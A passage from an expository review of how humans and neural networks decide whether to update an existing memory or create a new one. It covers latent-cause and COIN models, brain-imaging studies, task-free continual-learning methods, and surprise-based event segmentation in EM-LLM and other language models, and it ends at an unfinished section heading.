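The 2014 experiment was a more direct test because Gershman and colleagues designed it around a prediction of their theory. If a sudden change creates a new memory, later observations should interfere less with the memory of what came before the change.

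Thirty-two undergraduates saw sequences of 18 lines. Each line differed slightly from the last in length and angle, and the participants had to predict the next one. In half of the sequences, all the changes were small. In the other half, the change from the ninth line to the tenth was four times as large as usual. The first and last lines differed by about the same amount in both conditions, so a general tendency to remember recent lines could not explain a difference between the conditions. At the end of each sequence, participants redrew one of the first three lines from memory.

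After gradual sequences, the drawings were closer to the last line and further from the first than after sequences with a jump. The later lines had shifted the memory of the early line towards them, which is a merging error if the task is to recall the early line. The same change in what a person sees can therefore distort an existing memory more if it happens slowly, because no single step is large enough to prompt a new memory.

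Gershman and colleagues compared four models of the participants' behaviour. The models assumed either a single memory or several, with or without drift over time. Only the model with several drifting memories reproduced the pattern in the drawings. It also predicted individual drawings better than either single-memory model, although its parameters were not fitted to the drawings. Its advantage over the model with several memories and no drift was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). It forecast the participants' predictions of the next line no better than the drifting single-memory model did, so the evidence for separate memories comes from recall and not from moment-to-moment prediction.

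The experiment supports the claim that sudden changes protect earlier memories, but it doesn't show that people compare a new cause with all the old ones. The lines never returned to their earlier course after a jump, so a simpler rule that starts a new memory after every large change would give the same result.

Recordings from rats support the same conclusion. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, fire when a rat is in a particular place. Experimenters placed rats in enclosures ranging from a square to a circle. When the shape changed step by step, the firing pattern changed gradually. When the shapes came in a mixed order, the cells switched between one pattern for the squarer enclosures and another for the rounder ones. In a third outcome, people listening to a stream of artificial speech sometimes failed to notice that its structure had changed and didn't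 learn the new structure at all. Basic latent-cause models can't account for this because they assign every observation to some memory.

### COIN and graded updating

An experimenter can't directly tell from a change in behaviour whether a stored memory has changed or the learner has begun to use a different one. The COIN (contextual inference) model of motor learning, which James Heald, Máté Lengyel and Daniel Wolpert presented in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (2021), makes this distinction explicit. They studied people who moved a robotic handle towards a target while the robot pushed their hand sideways with a force that depended on the hand's speed. With practice, people learn to push back by the right amount.

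COIN keeps an estimate of the force for each context it has inferred, and its prior over contexts is related to the Chinese restaurant process. Before each movement, it calculates the probability of each context from the previous context and any visible cues. The movement compensates for the average of the estimates, weighted by those probabilities. After the movement, COIN recalculates the probabilities from the force the person felt and updates each estimate in proportion to the probability of its context.

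The assistant that stores commute times can apply the same rule. Suppose it has a 30-minute record for one office and a 45-minute record for another, and its user reports a 39-minute trip. It assigns a 60% probability to the trip being to the first office and 40% to the second, and uses a learning rate of 0.2. The first record rises by 0.2 × 0.6 × 9 = 1.08 minutes, to about 31.1. The second falls by 0.2 × 0.4 × 6 = 0.48 minutes, to about 44.5. If the assistant had to choose one office, it would have moved the first record to 31.8 and left the second unchanged.

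Graded updating limits the damage from a wrong choice because an input never fully updates a record it doesn't belong to. However, it introduces a small merging error each time the context is unclear. After many ambiguous trips, the two records will become more similar, and the contexts will be harder to tell apart. The 2017 model also scales its updates by probability, so both theories have this risk.

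The forecast can change even if neither record does. When the second office has a probability of 20%, the assistant forecasts a trip of 33 minutes. If a calendar entry raises that probability to 80%, the forecast becomes 42 minutes, although the assistant has learned nothing new about either route. Heald and colleagues use "proper learning" for a change in the stored estimates and "apparent learning" for a change in how much each estimate contributes. In these terms, the return of a rat's fear after a delay is apparent learning. So is much of the improvement in speed when people relearn a force, because they recognise the context sooner.

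Heald and colleagues tested COIN against an established rival theory. Participants practised against one force for a long time and then briefly against the opposite force, until their compensation had returned to about zero. The robot then held the hand on a straight path, so that there were no errors to learn from. Under these conditions, people briefly begin to compensate for the first force again. The rival theory explains this with two learning processes, one fast and one slow, in which the slow process retains some of the original training. During this phase, the experiment reintroduced the first force for just two movements. COIN predicted that the old compensation would then return strongly and persist, whereas the two-process theory predicted that it would soon fade. The compensation persisted, as COIN had predicted.

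In a second experiment, participants learned to associate each of two forces with a different visual cue. Heald and colleagues then measured how much a single movement changed one of the memories. The change was graded instead of all-or-nothing, and it depended on how well both the cue and the force matched that memory's context. These results support COIN more strongly than the animal simulations support the 2017 model, because they tested new predictions. However, they come from laboratory movements with clear feedback after every attempt, and an assistant receives far less feedback about a commute.

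### Creation and updating in the brain

Behaviour can show that a learner keeps separate memories, but not when each one began. Preston Lab's *Our new paper isolates moments of new memory creation from memory updating* (2026) describes a brain-imaging study that tried to find those moments. The researchers used a computational model of learning to predict, trial by trial, when each participant created or updated a memory, then compared brain activity at the two kinds of moment.

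The front part of the hippocampus and the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward and learning, both responded differently to creation and updating, whether or not the participant had answered correctly. Only the hippocampal difference predicted success. Participants who showed it more clearly early in training were more likely to master the task. *Distinct hippocampal mechanisms support concept formation and updating* (2024), a preprint with matching findings, gives the example of a child who learns that a bat is a mammal, not a bird. The child needs a new memory for the first bat but can update that memory after seeing a second, similar one.

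The finding fits the idea that the brain creates and updates memories through different operations. It is weaker evidence that the brain infers latent causes, because the computer model determined which trials counted as creation. Another model that selected similar trials would produce a similar difference in activity.

*To update or to separate* (Boeltzig, Siestrup and colleagues, 2026) compared the two operations by changing the material. In a scanner, 44 people listened to 60 short dialogues, three times each. For two thirds of the dialogues, the reply changed on the third hearing. Some new replies still answered the first speaker. For example, someone who had said they were a teacher might now say they were a musician. Both can be true, so the listener could update the existing memory. Other replies changed the subject completely, which should have prompted the listener to infer a new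 cause.

Both kinds of change activated areas at the side of the frontal lobe, in the temporal lobe and in the cerebellum. The coherent replies also activated areas along the midline of the frontal lobe. Boeltzig and colleagues interpret this additional activity as fitting new information into an existing memory. In a direct comparison, no region was more active for the replies that changed the subject. The study found a possible sign of updating but none of creating a new cause. Latent-cause theory doesn't require a dedicated region for creating causes, so the result doesn't refute it.

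The memory test was a greater problem for the theory. Boeltzig and colleagues had predicted that people would remember both versions of a reply better after a change of subject, because the brain would store them separately. But two days later, participants recognised the replies about equally well in all conditions. They were also better at recalling that an original reply had come first when its replacement was coherent, the opposite of what separate storage should produce. Earlier experiments by the same group had found the predicted benefit after large errors. Boeltzig and colleagues suggest that coherent conversations are easier to remember in general, which could have hidden the benefit here. A fairer test of the theory would use replies that all made sense but differed in how unexpected they were.

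## Neural networks that find their own task boundaries

In latent-cause models, the learner sorts its own experience into separate memories. Most continual learning methods for neural networks rely on the programmer to do this sorting. In standard experiments, the programmer divides the training data into tasks, which are contexts with known boundaries, and the network learns them one after another.

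Many methods use task boundaries to limit forgetting. When a task ends, regularisation methods identify which weights mattered for it and penalise later changes to them. Expansion methods add a new part to the network when the next task begins. Both kinds depend on knowledge of the boundaries. Replay methods mix stored examples of earlier tasks into later training. The simplest versions work without boundaries, but others use them to divide the storage among tasks.

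Some experiments also tell the network which task it is doing when it makes a prediction. Deployed systems rarely get this information, and it makes the problem much easier. For example, Split-CIFAR100, a common benchmark, divides 100 classes of images into 20 tasks of five classes each, so knowing the task number reduces the possible answers from 100 to five.

### A mixture of experts that grows

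*A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (Lee, Ha and colleagues, 2020) presented one of the first expansion methods that do not need to be given task boundaries. The method keeps a set of small networks called experts, each responsible for part of the data, and adds more when the data require them. It is based on the Dirichlet process mixture, which uses the same Chinese restaurant prior as the latent-cause models.

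Each expert contains two networks. A classifier predicts an image's label, and a density model estimates how probable the image is, given the data the expert has learned from. The density models are used to choose the right expert for each image. Training a single network to choose would be simpler, but that network would also have to learn continually, so it would forget how to recognise earlier tasks. Training a new density model doesn't change the old ones.

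For each labelled image, the method calculates these scores:

score of an existing expert = N × P(label given image) × P(image)

score of a new expert = α × P₀(label given image) × P₀(image)

Here N is the number of earlier examples assigned to the expert, and P is that expert's probabilities. P₀ is the probabilities from an untrained network with random weights, and α is the concentration parameter from the Chinese restaurant process. Dividing each score by the total gives each network's share of responsibility for the image.

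Suppose expert A has learned from 600 images and expert B from 200. For a new image, the product of the two probabilities is 0.0001 under A, 0.002 under B and 0.01 under the new, untrained expert. If α is 10, the scores are 0.06, 0.4 and 0.1, and B has the largest share, at 71%. If α is 100, the new expert's score rises to 1 and its share to 68%.

The next step depends on which score is highest:

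- If it belongs to an existing expert, the method trains the existing experts on the image in proportion to their shares. This is the same kind of graded updating as in the COIN model.
- If it belongs to the new expert, the method puts the image in a buffer with room for 500 or 1,000 examples.
- When the buffer is full, the method pauses the stream, trains a new expert on the contents until it stops improving, and empties the buffer.

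To classify an unlabelled image, the method averages all the classifiers' answers. It weights each answer by N × P(image), because without a label only the density models can show which expert is relevant.

The buffer is necessary because a network trained on one example just memorises it. The buffer also prevents a single odd image from creating an expert, but the image stays there and becomes training data for the next expert. The design assumes that everything in the buffer belongs to one context, which Lee and colleagues found acceptable when neighbouring examples are closely related. If two new tasks alternated, one expert would learn both, which is a merging error.

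### Results on streams of images

Lee and colleagues tested the method on streams of small images, with networks of between 0.5 and 19 million parameters. Split-MNIST presents handwritten digits in five pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Split-CIFAR10 presents ten kinds of picture, also in five pairs. Another stream switches from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. The table gives the accuracy after one pass through the data, averaged over ten runs.

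| Stream | Plain training | Replay | Mixture of experts | Same data, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | 19% | 86% | 93% | 96% |
| Digits, then house numbers | 83% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 18% | 44% | 45% | 63% |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 2% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

The replay baseline stored a random sample of 500 or 1,000 past examples and mixed them into training. The last column is a reference point rather than a continual-learning method, because shuffling removes the task order that causes forgetting. The mixture compared most favorably with replay on the stream with the most tasks, where 1,000 stored examples meant only about 50 per task. But 20% is still poor, given that an ordinary network reached 74% on the same pictures after many passes over shuffled data.

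Most of the errors came from choosing the wrong expert rather than from forgetting. On Split-CIFAR10, the classifiers were 88% accurate on their own tasks, both just after each task and at the end of the stream, so they had forgotten essentially nothing. However, the density models identified the right task only 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Multiplying 88% by 48% gives 42%, close to the overall accuracy of 45%. On Split-CIFAR100, the density models identified the right task 31% of the time.

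Hiding the task boundaries during training barely reduced accuracy on the easiest stream. With four passes over each task of Split-MNIST, the mixture scored 93.8% when it received the task labels in training and 93.7% when it inferred them. Several well-known regularisation methods scored about 20% even with those labels, because they had no task identity at test time. In another version of Split-MNIST, where each task faded gradually into the next, the mixture scored 93% and replay scored 89%.

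When the whole Split-CIFAR10 sequence repeated ten times, replay did better than the mixture, with 51% accuracy against 47%, because each repetition refreshed replay's stored examples. On Split-MNIST, the mixture stayed ahead when the sequence repeated, but its average size grew from 524,000 to 616,000 parameters. The increase is roughly the size of one expert, which suggests that the mixture created a duplicate expert for some returning data. Lee and colleagues describe removing duplicates by comparing how pairs of experts score the same data. In one run with seven experts for five tasks, removing two reduced accuracy from 87.1% to 86.0%.

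Lee and colleagues also had to adjust α until the number of experts matched the number of tasks in the classification tests. On Split-MNIST, they set the natural logarithm of α to −400. At −600, the method created about three experts and accuracy fell to 54%. At 80, it created about 14 and accuracy hardly changed, but the system was almost three times as large. They suggest tuning α on early data, such as the first half of the alphabet, and keeping that value for the rest. This should work if later tasks differ from one another about as much as the early ones do.

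With values this extreme, α acts more as a threshold for how badly the existing experts must fit before a new one is added than as a belief about how often new tasks appear. An expert's count of 12,000 images adds only 9.4 to its log score, while α subtracts 400 from the log score of a new expert, so the usual preference for well-used contexts has almost no influence.

### Vigilance in adaptive resonance theory

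An explicit threshold of this kind appeared in neural networks in the 1980s. Stephen Grossberg and Gail Carpenter developed adaptive resonance theory to explain how a brain or a network can learn new categories without losing old ones. Their networks store a prototype for each category. When an input arrives, the network finds the best-matching category and checks whether the match meets a threshold called vigilance. If it does, the network adjusts that prototype towards the input. If not, it suppresses the category and tries the next best. If no category matches well enough, the network uses an unused unit to store the input as a new category.

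In the simplest version, inputs are lists of features that are present or absent, and the match is the share of the input's features that the prototype also has. If an input has ten features and the best prototype has seven of them, the match is 70%. With vigilance at 60%, the network accepts the input and narrows the prototype to the shared features, but at 80% it rejects the match and keeps searching. Higher vigilance produces many narrow categories and more splitting errors, while lower vigilance produces a few broad ones and more merging errors.

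The vigilance test measures only how well an old category fits, not whether a new one would fit better. A corrupted input, like the mistyped 300-minute commute, can therefore fail to match every prototype and get its own category. The Dirichlet process mixture does compare the old experts with a new one, but it uses an untrained network for the comparison, which only crudely approximates what a new expert would learn. The categories in basic resonance networks also depend on input order, which is a drawback for a system that cannot control that order.

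### Detecting a change with a saved network

A learner can also detect a task change directly, without modelling the images in each task. Exact Bayesian change-point detection takes too much computation to run over millions of weights. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen, 2020) reduces each batch of data to a single number, based on how badly a checkpoint, a saved earlier copy of the network, predicts it. Because the checkpoint is frozen, its scores stay around a constant average until the data change. The current network's errors would fall as it learned, which could trigger a false detection.

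The method tests a window of 100 batches. It asks whether one bell curve describes all the scores, or whether two curves, one before some dividing point and one after it, describe them much better. For each possible dividing point, it calculates

Z = n ln S − n₁ ln S₁ − n₂ ln S₂

where n, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scores in the whole window and its two parts, and S, S₁ and S₂ are their variances. It uses the dividing point with the largest Z.

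Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their average rises from 0.2 to 0.5 halfway through the window. The variance is 0.01 within each half and 0.0325 over the whole window, so Z is 100 × ln 3.25, or about 118. If the average rises only to 0.25, Z is about 6. The threshold in the first test after a new task begins is about 35, so the method would detect the large rise and miss the small one. These settings keep the probability of a false alarm during any one task below 1 in 10,000 if the scores are independent and follow a bell curve.

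After an alarm, the system adds a new output layer for the new task. It can also restore the network to the last checkpoint from before the change. This removes the updates made with new-task data before the test had enough evidence to raise the alarm, which limits the merging error caused by detection delay.

Titsias and colleagues measured accuracy as the number of correct detections divided by the number of distinct change points, counting both real and reported ones. On Split-MNIST with ten images per batch, their method scored 1.00, and the best setting of a Bayesian detector scored 0.71. The hardest stream had 40 tasks, each of which replaced only one of the previous task's five kinds of image. On that stream, their method scored 0.24 against 0.07 with ten images per batch, and 0.98 against 0.96 with 100. Larger batches helped because averaging over more images makes the scores used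 to detect changes less noisy.

The Bayesian detector may have been at a disadvantage because it raised an alarm when the probability that a new run had just begun passed a cut-off. Knoblauch and colleagues had already found that a similar rule gave mostly false alarms on the well data. The streams suited both methods, because every task lasted at least 500 batches and no task returned.

### Keeping several hypotheses

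Checking for changes one batch at a time can miss evidence that builds up slowly. Li, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning*, delay the decision until later data can inform it. Their method represents its stored knowledge of each parameter as a bell curve. With each new batch, it considers two possibilities. If nothing has changed, it carries the curve forward as it is. If something has changed, it widens the curve around the same centre, which discards only part of the earlier learning and gives new data more influence.

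Suppose an assistant estimates that the average commute is 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and single trips vary around the average by 3 minutes. A change in the commute would raise the standard deviation of the estimate from 1 minute to 3. After a 39-minute trip, the estimate becomes 30.9 minutes if nothing has changed and 34.5 if something has. If the probability of a change was 5% before the trip, it is 19% afterward, so an assistant that had to choose immediately would assume nothing has changed.

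If the next trip also takes 39 minutes, Bayes' rule gives a 67% probability that a single change occurred just before the first of the two 39-minute trips. Under that hypothesis, the estimate is now 36 minutes. An assistant that had already discarded the hypothesis would give only a 14% probability that a change occurred before the second trip, so it would again choose no change and estimate 31.6 minutes.

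The number of possible histories doubles with every batch, so Li and colleagues use beam search, keeping only a few of the most probable ones, usually three or six. Their version also keeps some less probable histories, because the most probable ones tend to differ only in the latest decision.

The main comparison was with constant forgetting, a method that widens its curves by the same amount at every step and never tries to detect a change. The two methods performed about equally well in the neural-network tests. The networks classified 100 successive batches of pictures while the experimenters rotated, shifted or resized all the images every few batches. With six hypotheses, Li and colleagues' method reached 69.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 69.8% for constant forgetting, and the margins of error overlapped. Li and colleagues suggest that constant forgetting did well because the changes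 came at fairly regular intervals.

Detection was more useful on real records with irregular changes, where the model was a linear regression instead of a neural network. Compared with constant forgetting, detection lowered the average error by 8% on gas-sensor readings and 46% on electricity prices. Keeping several hypotheses added little on these records, and on electricity prices a single hypothesis did as well as six. Like the basic change-point detectors, the method has no separate store for old contexts.

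### Shared words in Norwegian and Swedish

A network that has found the boundary between two tasks must still determine how much knowledge they should share. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Norwegian who travels to Sweden and starts learning Swedish. "Water" is *vann* in Norwegian and *vatten* in Swedish, but "book" is *bok* in both. Storing the two languages together makes *vatten* interfere with *vann*, while storing them in completely separate networks means learning *bok* twice.

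The Latent Cause Network (LCNet) uses a single network for all contexts and gives it a different list of random numbers as an extra input in each context. Long random lists are rarely similar, so each one pushes the network's internal activity in a different direction. The shared weights can then store what the contexts have in common, while the connections from the list store the differences.

LCNet has to infer which list to use. It makes a prediction with each stored list and with a spare one that represents a new context. It then chooses the most probable context by comparing the prediction errors and applying a prior that favours staying in the current context.

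Lu and colleagues first trained LCNet on four mathematical curves, one after another. Each curve was the sum of a part that all four shared and a part of its own. They compared LCNet with an ordinary network and with a model that used a separate network for each curve, and repeated the test 100 times. The ordinary network forgot the earlier curves badly, LCNet forgot a little, and the separate networks forgot nothing. However, the separate networks learned the fourth curve no faster than the first, while LCNet and the ordinary network learned much faster after the first curve. When the researchers cut LCNet's connection to the context list, it produced the shared part of the curves, which shows that it had stored the shared part and the parts specific to each curve in different places.

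This test is a weak measure of how well LCNet finds boundaries, because each curve came with a clear signal that made the inference easy. A harder test used 25 hours of video of everyday activities, with no labels for the start and end of each activity. LCNet's context switches tended to coincide with the moments when human viewers pressed a button to mark a new activity. An earlier model, SEM 2.0, matched the viewers slightly better. It keeps a separate network for each context but starts each new one from the weights of a general network trained on everything, which is another way to avoid learning *bok* from nothing. Lee and colleagues similarly let new experts use features from older ones, which made their system 38% smaller on Split-MNIST without a clear loss of accuracy.

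LCNet can't merge contexts, so if it mistakenly splits one context into two, the split is permanent. Inference also takes more computation as the number of contexts grows. Only one context can be active at a time, which is a problem when a situation combines two. Lu and colleagues give the example of a person drinking coffee on a helicopter, where a learner should draw on knowledge of both.

Sharing can also damage old knowledge. Negulescu (2026), in *Information as Structural Alignment*, describes a small simulation with two deliberately contradictory contexts, in which one feature keeps its meaning and another reverses it. The system stores corrections that each affect only nearby inputs. In the second context, it switches off all the old corrections, then restores those that agree with the new feedback. Sharing raised accuracy in the second context from 95% to 97%, but reduced it in the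 first from 95% to 78%. Without sharing, the system forgot nothing.

Negulescu also reports that, with a fixed pretrained network processing the images, accuracy on earlier tasks in Split-CIFAR100 fell by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. Low forgetting alone does not show that a system learns well. In the small simulation, a version that learned nothing had zero forgetting but stayed at 50% accuracy. The work comes from Negulescu's own foundation, so the results need independent replication.

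### Failed actions and fixed weights

An agent that acts on its environment has another kind of evidence that the context has changed: its actions stop working. *Homeostatic Continual Learning* (Jin, 2026) describes an agent that chooses how many servers to run so that a computing service responds quickly enough. It has learned a good rule based on how often data packets arrive. When the packets suddenly become larger, the rule fails, and the agent infers a new context and learns a second rule. After 30 such cases, it looks for a measurement that was unusual whenever the old rule failed. It finds packet size and from then on uses it to choose between the rules before acting.

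This lets the agent recognise either context in advance, which a detector that only raises alarms doesn't allow. The demonstration was very small, with one simulated server pool, four measurements, two contexts and 100 time steps. Packet size was constant within each context, outcomes had no random variation, and only one relevant measurement changed between contexts. If an irrelevant measurement had changed at the same time, the agent could not have told from these data which one mattered.

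Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, avoid overwriting by training their system once and never changing its weights after release. The system then learns by adding labelled examples to a memory store. An encoder converts each new image and the stored examples into short lists of numbers, and a pretrained model called TabPFN predicts the new image's label from these lists and the stored labels. A new disease or a new hospital's scanner requires new examples but no further training.

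The advance training has to teach the system how to learn from examples. In some rounds, the labels follow a random rule that changes each round, so the system can answer only by working out the rule from the examples. In others, the images are distorted versions of familiar ones with the same labels, which prepares the system for a change of scanner. The training images also come with descriptions of simple features, such as a vertical stroke in a letter. The designers choose features that will still be useful later, so they need some idea of what the future data will look like.

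The system was tested on handwritten characters and chest X-rays. None of the handwriting classes in the stream had appeared in the advance training, while the X-ray test was less demanding because only the individual images had to be new. Narayanan and colleagues report minimal forgetting and accuracy competitive with other methods. Fixed weights rule out catastrophic forgetting during the stream, but new examples can still change the answers for old classes because every prediction depends on the whole set of stored examples.

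The system doesn't need to know which task an image belongs to, but the choice between revising knowledge and opening a new context remains. If a hospital changes its definition of a disease, the old examples now have the wrong labels and stay in memory beside the new ones until someone removes them. If instead a second hospital joins with a different definition, both sets of labels are correct, and the system needs to know which hospital an image came from. Frozen weights alone can't resolve either case, because the answer depends on which examples the memory store keeps and supplies.

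## EM-LLM and the division of long text into events

Before a system can retrieve a past experience from memory, it has to decide where that experience began and ended. A language model receives a book or a long conversation as one unbroken sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the system stores the sequence in blocks of a fixed size, a block may stop halfway through an explanation or join the end of one subject to the start of another. *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (Fountas, Benfeghoul et al., 2024) presented EM-LLM, a method that divides the text at tokens to which the model assigned a low probability. It works with an existing model without further training.

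EM-LLM builds on attention, the operation through which a language model draws on earlier text. Each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and takes most of its information from the values whose keys match best. In a very long text, comparing every token with all the earlier ones takes too much computation. EM-LLM therefore gives the model full access only to the most recent text. It stores the older keys and values as events and retrieves a few events when they seem relevant.

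### The surprise threshold

A token may begin a new event if

surprise of the token > μ + γσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of surprise over a window of recent tokens, and γ sets how far above the mean a token's surprise has to be. The test adds almost no computation, because the model already calculates the probability of each token.

Suppose the window holds eight tokens and γ is 2. The table shows two tokens that arrive one after the other.

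| Surprise of the new token | Previous eight values | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | New event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2, 3, 1, 2, 4, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 | 0.87 | 4.23 | Yes |
| 5 | 3, 1, 2, 4, 2, 3, 3, 6 | 3.0 | 1.41 | 5.83 | No |

A surprise of 6 means that the model gave the token a probability of about 0.25%. The next token would have passed the earlier threshold, but it misses the new one because the 6 has raised both the mean and the standard deviation. The moving window therefore makes one difficult phrase less likely to produce a cluster of boundaries. With γ at 1, the thresholds would be 3.37 and 4.41, and both tokens could begin an event. In a test on English books, Fountas and colleagues set γ to 0.001, which puts the threshold almost exactly at the recent mean. The resulting events are probably much shorter than the scenes a reader would recognise.

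EM-LLM's rule is closer to a Shewhart control chart with moving limits than to Bayesian change-point detection, which Fountas and colleagues compare it to. Like the vigilance test, it doesn't check whether a new event would fit the input better than the current one.

### Refinement and retrieval

The most surprising token may come a little after the subject has changed. EM-LLM can correct this by comparing the keys of nearby tokens, since related tokens tend to have similar keys. For each boundary, it tries every position back to the previous boundary and chooses the one that best keeps similar tokens together.

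Suppose the first three of six tokens concern a train journey and the last three a meeting. Two tokens' keys have a similarity of 1 if the tokens concern the same subject and 0.1 if they don't. If the surprise rule starts the new event at the fifth token, the similarities between tokens on opposite sides of the boundary add up to 2.6. Moving the boundary to the fourth token reduces the total to 0.9. EM-LLM can score such moves by conductance, which compares the similarity across a boundary with the similarity inside the events, or by modularity, which compares the similarity inside an event with the similarity expected by chance. Modularity gave the best results.

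To find old information, EM-LLM compares the current query with a few representative tokens from each event and retrieves the events that match best. It also retrieves their neighbours, the events just before or after them. If a user asks why they were late on Monday, the best match may be the event in which they complained about arriving late, while the roadworks that delayed them are in the event before. Neighbours leave less room for other similar events, and the method worked best when they filled no more than half of the space for retrieved events. Each layer of the model selects events separately.

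### Results on long texts

Fountas and colleagues tested EM-LLM with five small open models on LongBench, which includes tasks such as answering questions about long documents and summarising them. They also tested three of the models on ∞-Bench, which has longer texts. The main baseline was InfLLM, which also retrieves blocks of keys and values but makes every block the same size. Comparing it with the version of EM-LLM that uses only the surprise threshold therefore comes closest to testing segmentation by itself. The table compares average scores.

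| Base model | LongBench, fixed blocks | LongBench, surprise only | ∞-Bench, fixed blocks | ∞-Bench, surprise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.9 | 43.4 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 47.0 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 51.6 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5 | 35.4 | – | – |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 34.2 | 34.9 | – | – |

The gains on LongBench are small, and two of the three models did worse on ∞-Bench. The larger gains come mostly from single tasks. Mistral's score for finding the right passage rose from 64 to 83, which accounts for over four fifths of its improvement on LongBench. Almost all of LLaMA 3.1's gain on ∞-Bench came from looking up entries in a long list, where its score rose from 81 to 97. Mistral's score on the same lookup task fell from 96 to 92.

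Refinement raised the LongBench average with two of the five models and lowered it with three, and adding neighbouring events also raised it with two and lowered it with three. Refinement increased the time to process 512 tokens from 1.57 to 2.27 seconds, compared with 1.40 seconds for InfLLM. Fountas and colleagues stress that EM-LLM beat InfLLM on most tasks, but they often compare InfLLM with the best of four versions of EM-LLM, which favours their method. Their largest relative gain, 40%, was a rise from 7.5 to 10.5.

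Fountas and colleagues also report that, with LLaMA 3.1, EM-LLM averaged 51.6 on LongBench, against 39.3 for a model that reads the whole text. The entire lead comes from four tasks: classifying questions, summarising chats and two code-completion tests. On the other eleven, the model that read everything was slightly ahead, at 49.0 to 47.9. It scored only 4.5 for classifying questions, against 71.5 for EM-LLM. They suggest that attention becomes diluted over long texts, but answers in the wrong format could also produce scores that low. EM-LLM's clearer advantage is the length of text it can handle. It could always find a pass key hidden in about five million tokens, far more than the base model can read at once.

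### Rare words and quiet changes

Fountas and colleagues tested whether EM-LLM's events resemble those that people perceive by comparing its boundaries with ones that listeners had marked in recorded stories. The surprise-based boundaries were closer to the listeners' than fixed or random ones were, as measured by how far one set would have to move to match the other. With more standard measures, the methods hardly differed. Fountas and colleagues also selected as many human boundaries as EM-LLM had found, so the comparison couldn't show whether EM-LLM divides a story too finely.

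An earlier study, *Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening* (2023), gives a reason to doubt the rule itself. It compared listeners' event boundaries in three stories with predictions from GPT-2, an early language model. The boundaries coincided with rises in Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes the model's expectations, but not with rises in the surprise of the word itself, which EM-LLM uses.

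The two measures can differ greatly. If a user mentions that their usual train stops at Ashby-de-la-Zouch, the name is very improbable, but the user still takes the same train. An unusual surname or a typing error can also be improbable without indicating any change in the user's situation. "I work at the other office now" contains only common words, yet it changes what the assistant should expect about the user's mornings.

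Evidence for a change can also be spread over several words. Suppose that after the first eight values in the example, six tokens in a row each have a surprise of 4, and that a model with information about the new office would have assigned each a surprise of 2.5. Together the six tokens favour a change by e⁹, or about 8,100 to 1. With γ at 2, EM-LLM finds no boundary, because the threshold starts at 4.23 and never falls below that. A CUSUM test with a model of the new situation would have added up the evidence.

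People form event boundaries even when they know when a change will come. Shim, Mugisho and colleagues, in *Generating event boundaries in memory without prediction error*, showed participants sequences of images and asked them to spot repeats within the current sequence. In one condition, a clock counted down to the next sequence. Participants later remembered the order of two images better when both came from the same sequence than when they came from neighbouring ones, and the clock made almost no difference to this effect. In a further experiment, the effect appeared only when the task required participants to keep track of the current sequence. Shim and colleagues conclude that a boundary forms when people stop holding recent information in mind, whether or not anything has surprised them.

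Those sequences were random images, but stories provide similar evidence. Pettijohn, in *Causality and Expectedness in Establishing Event Boundaries*, found that foreshadowing made a shift in a story as expected as the surrounding text, yet readers still noticed it. A threshold on surprise could miss such a shift.

Measuring surprise over whole events would reduce the influence of single words. *Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses* (2025) used a language model to predict how two stories would continue, then measured how far each event differed in meaning from the prediction. These measurements correlated with people's ratings of surprise. But this method can only score events whose boundaries have already been identified.

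### Asking a model to mark the events

A designer can also ask a language model to divide the text instead of measuring surprise. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3 to copy out three stories and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They compared its answers with a consensus based on when many listeners had pressed a button to mark event boundaries. They measured disagreement by Hamming distance, which here is the share of sentence endings that only one version marks as a boundary.

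For a story of seven and a half minutes, GPT-3's distance from the consensus was 0.255, significantly smaller than expected by chance. Its average over repeated runs was 0.261, significantly closer to the consensus than the individual listeners' average of 0.281. When the listeners heard the story again, their average fell to 0.252 and no longer differed significantly from GPT-3's. GPT-3 tended to mark too many events. In one story it marked 139, while the consensus had 30. Asking it for "long" events reduced the number to 76 and the distance from 0.264 to 0.168.

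Hamming distance favors versions with few boundaries, because most sentence endings are not boundaries. The reported figures imply that the short story had 94 possible positions, and that the first consensus marked 19 of them. A version with no boundaries would differ from that consensus at only those 19 positions, for a distance of 0.20, which is lower (better) than the distance for either GPT-3 or the average listener. The comparison with chance is better evidence of real agreement, because it kept the number of boundaries the same.

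Panela, Barnett and colleagues gave a similar instruction to GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0 in *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (2025). Twenty people divided three passages of about 1,500 words from a memoir into events, and each model did so 20 times at each of three levels of randomness. Except at the highest level of randomness, groups of GPT-4 runs shared a larger proportion of event boundaries with groups of readers than two groups of readers shared with each other. LLaMA 3.0 marked more events than the readers did, and its boundaries matched theirs less closely than the readers' boundaries matched one another.

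GPT-4's advantage may partly reflect the scoring method. Panela and colleagues counted every local peak in a group's responses as a boundary, then divided the number of matches by the smaller group's total. Ten nearly identical runs produce far fewer stray boundaries than ten different readers. In a separate test, eleven people were confident that GPT-4's boundaries were real but undecided, on average, about marks placed in the middle of events, so people don't reliably reject misplaced boundaries.

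### Topics and episodes in agent memory

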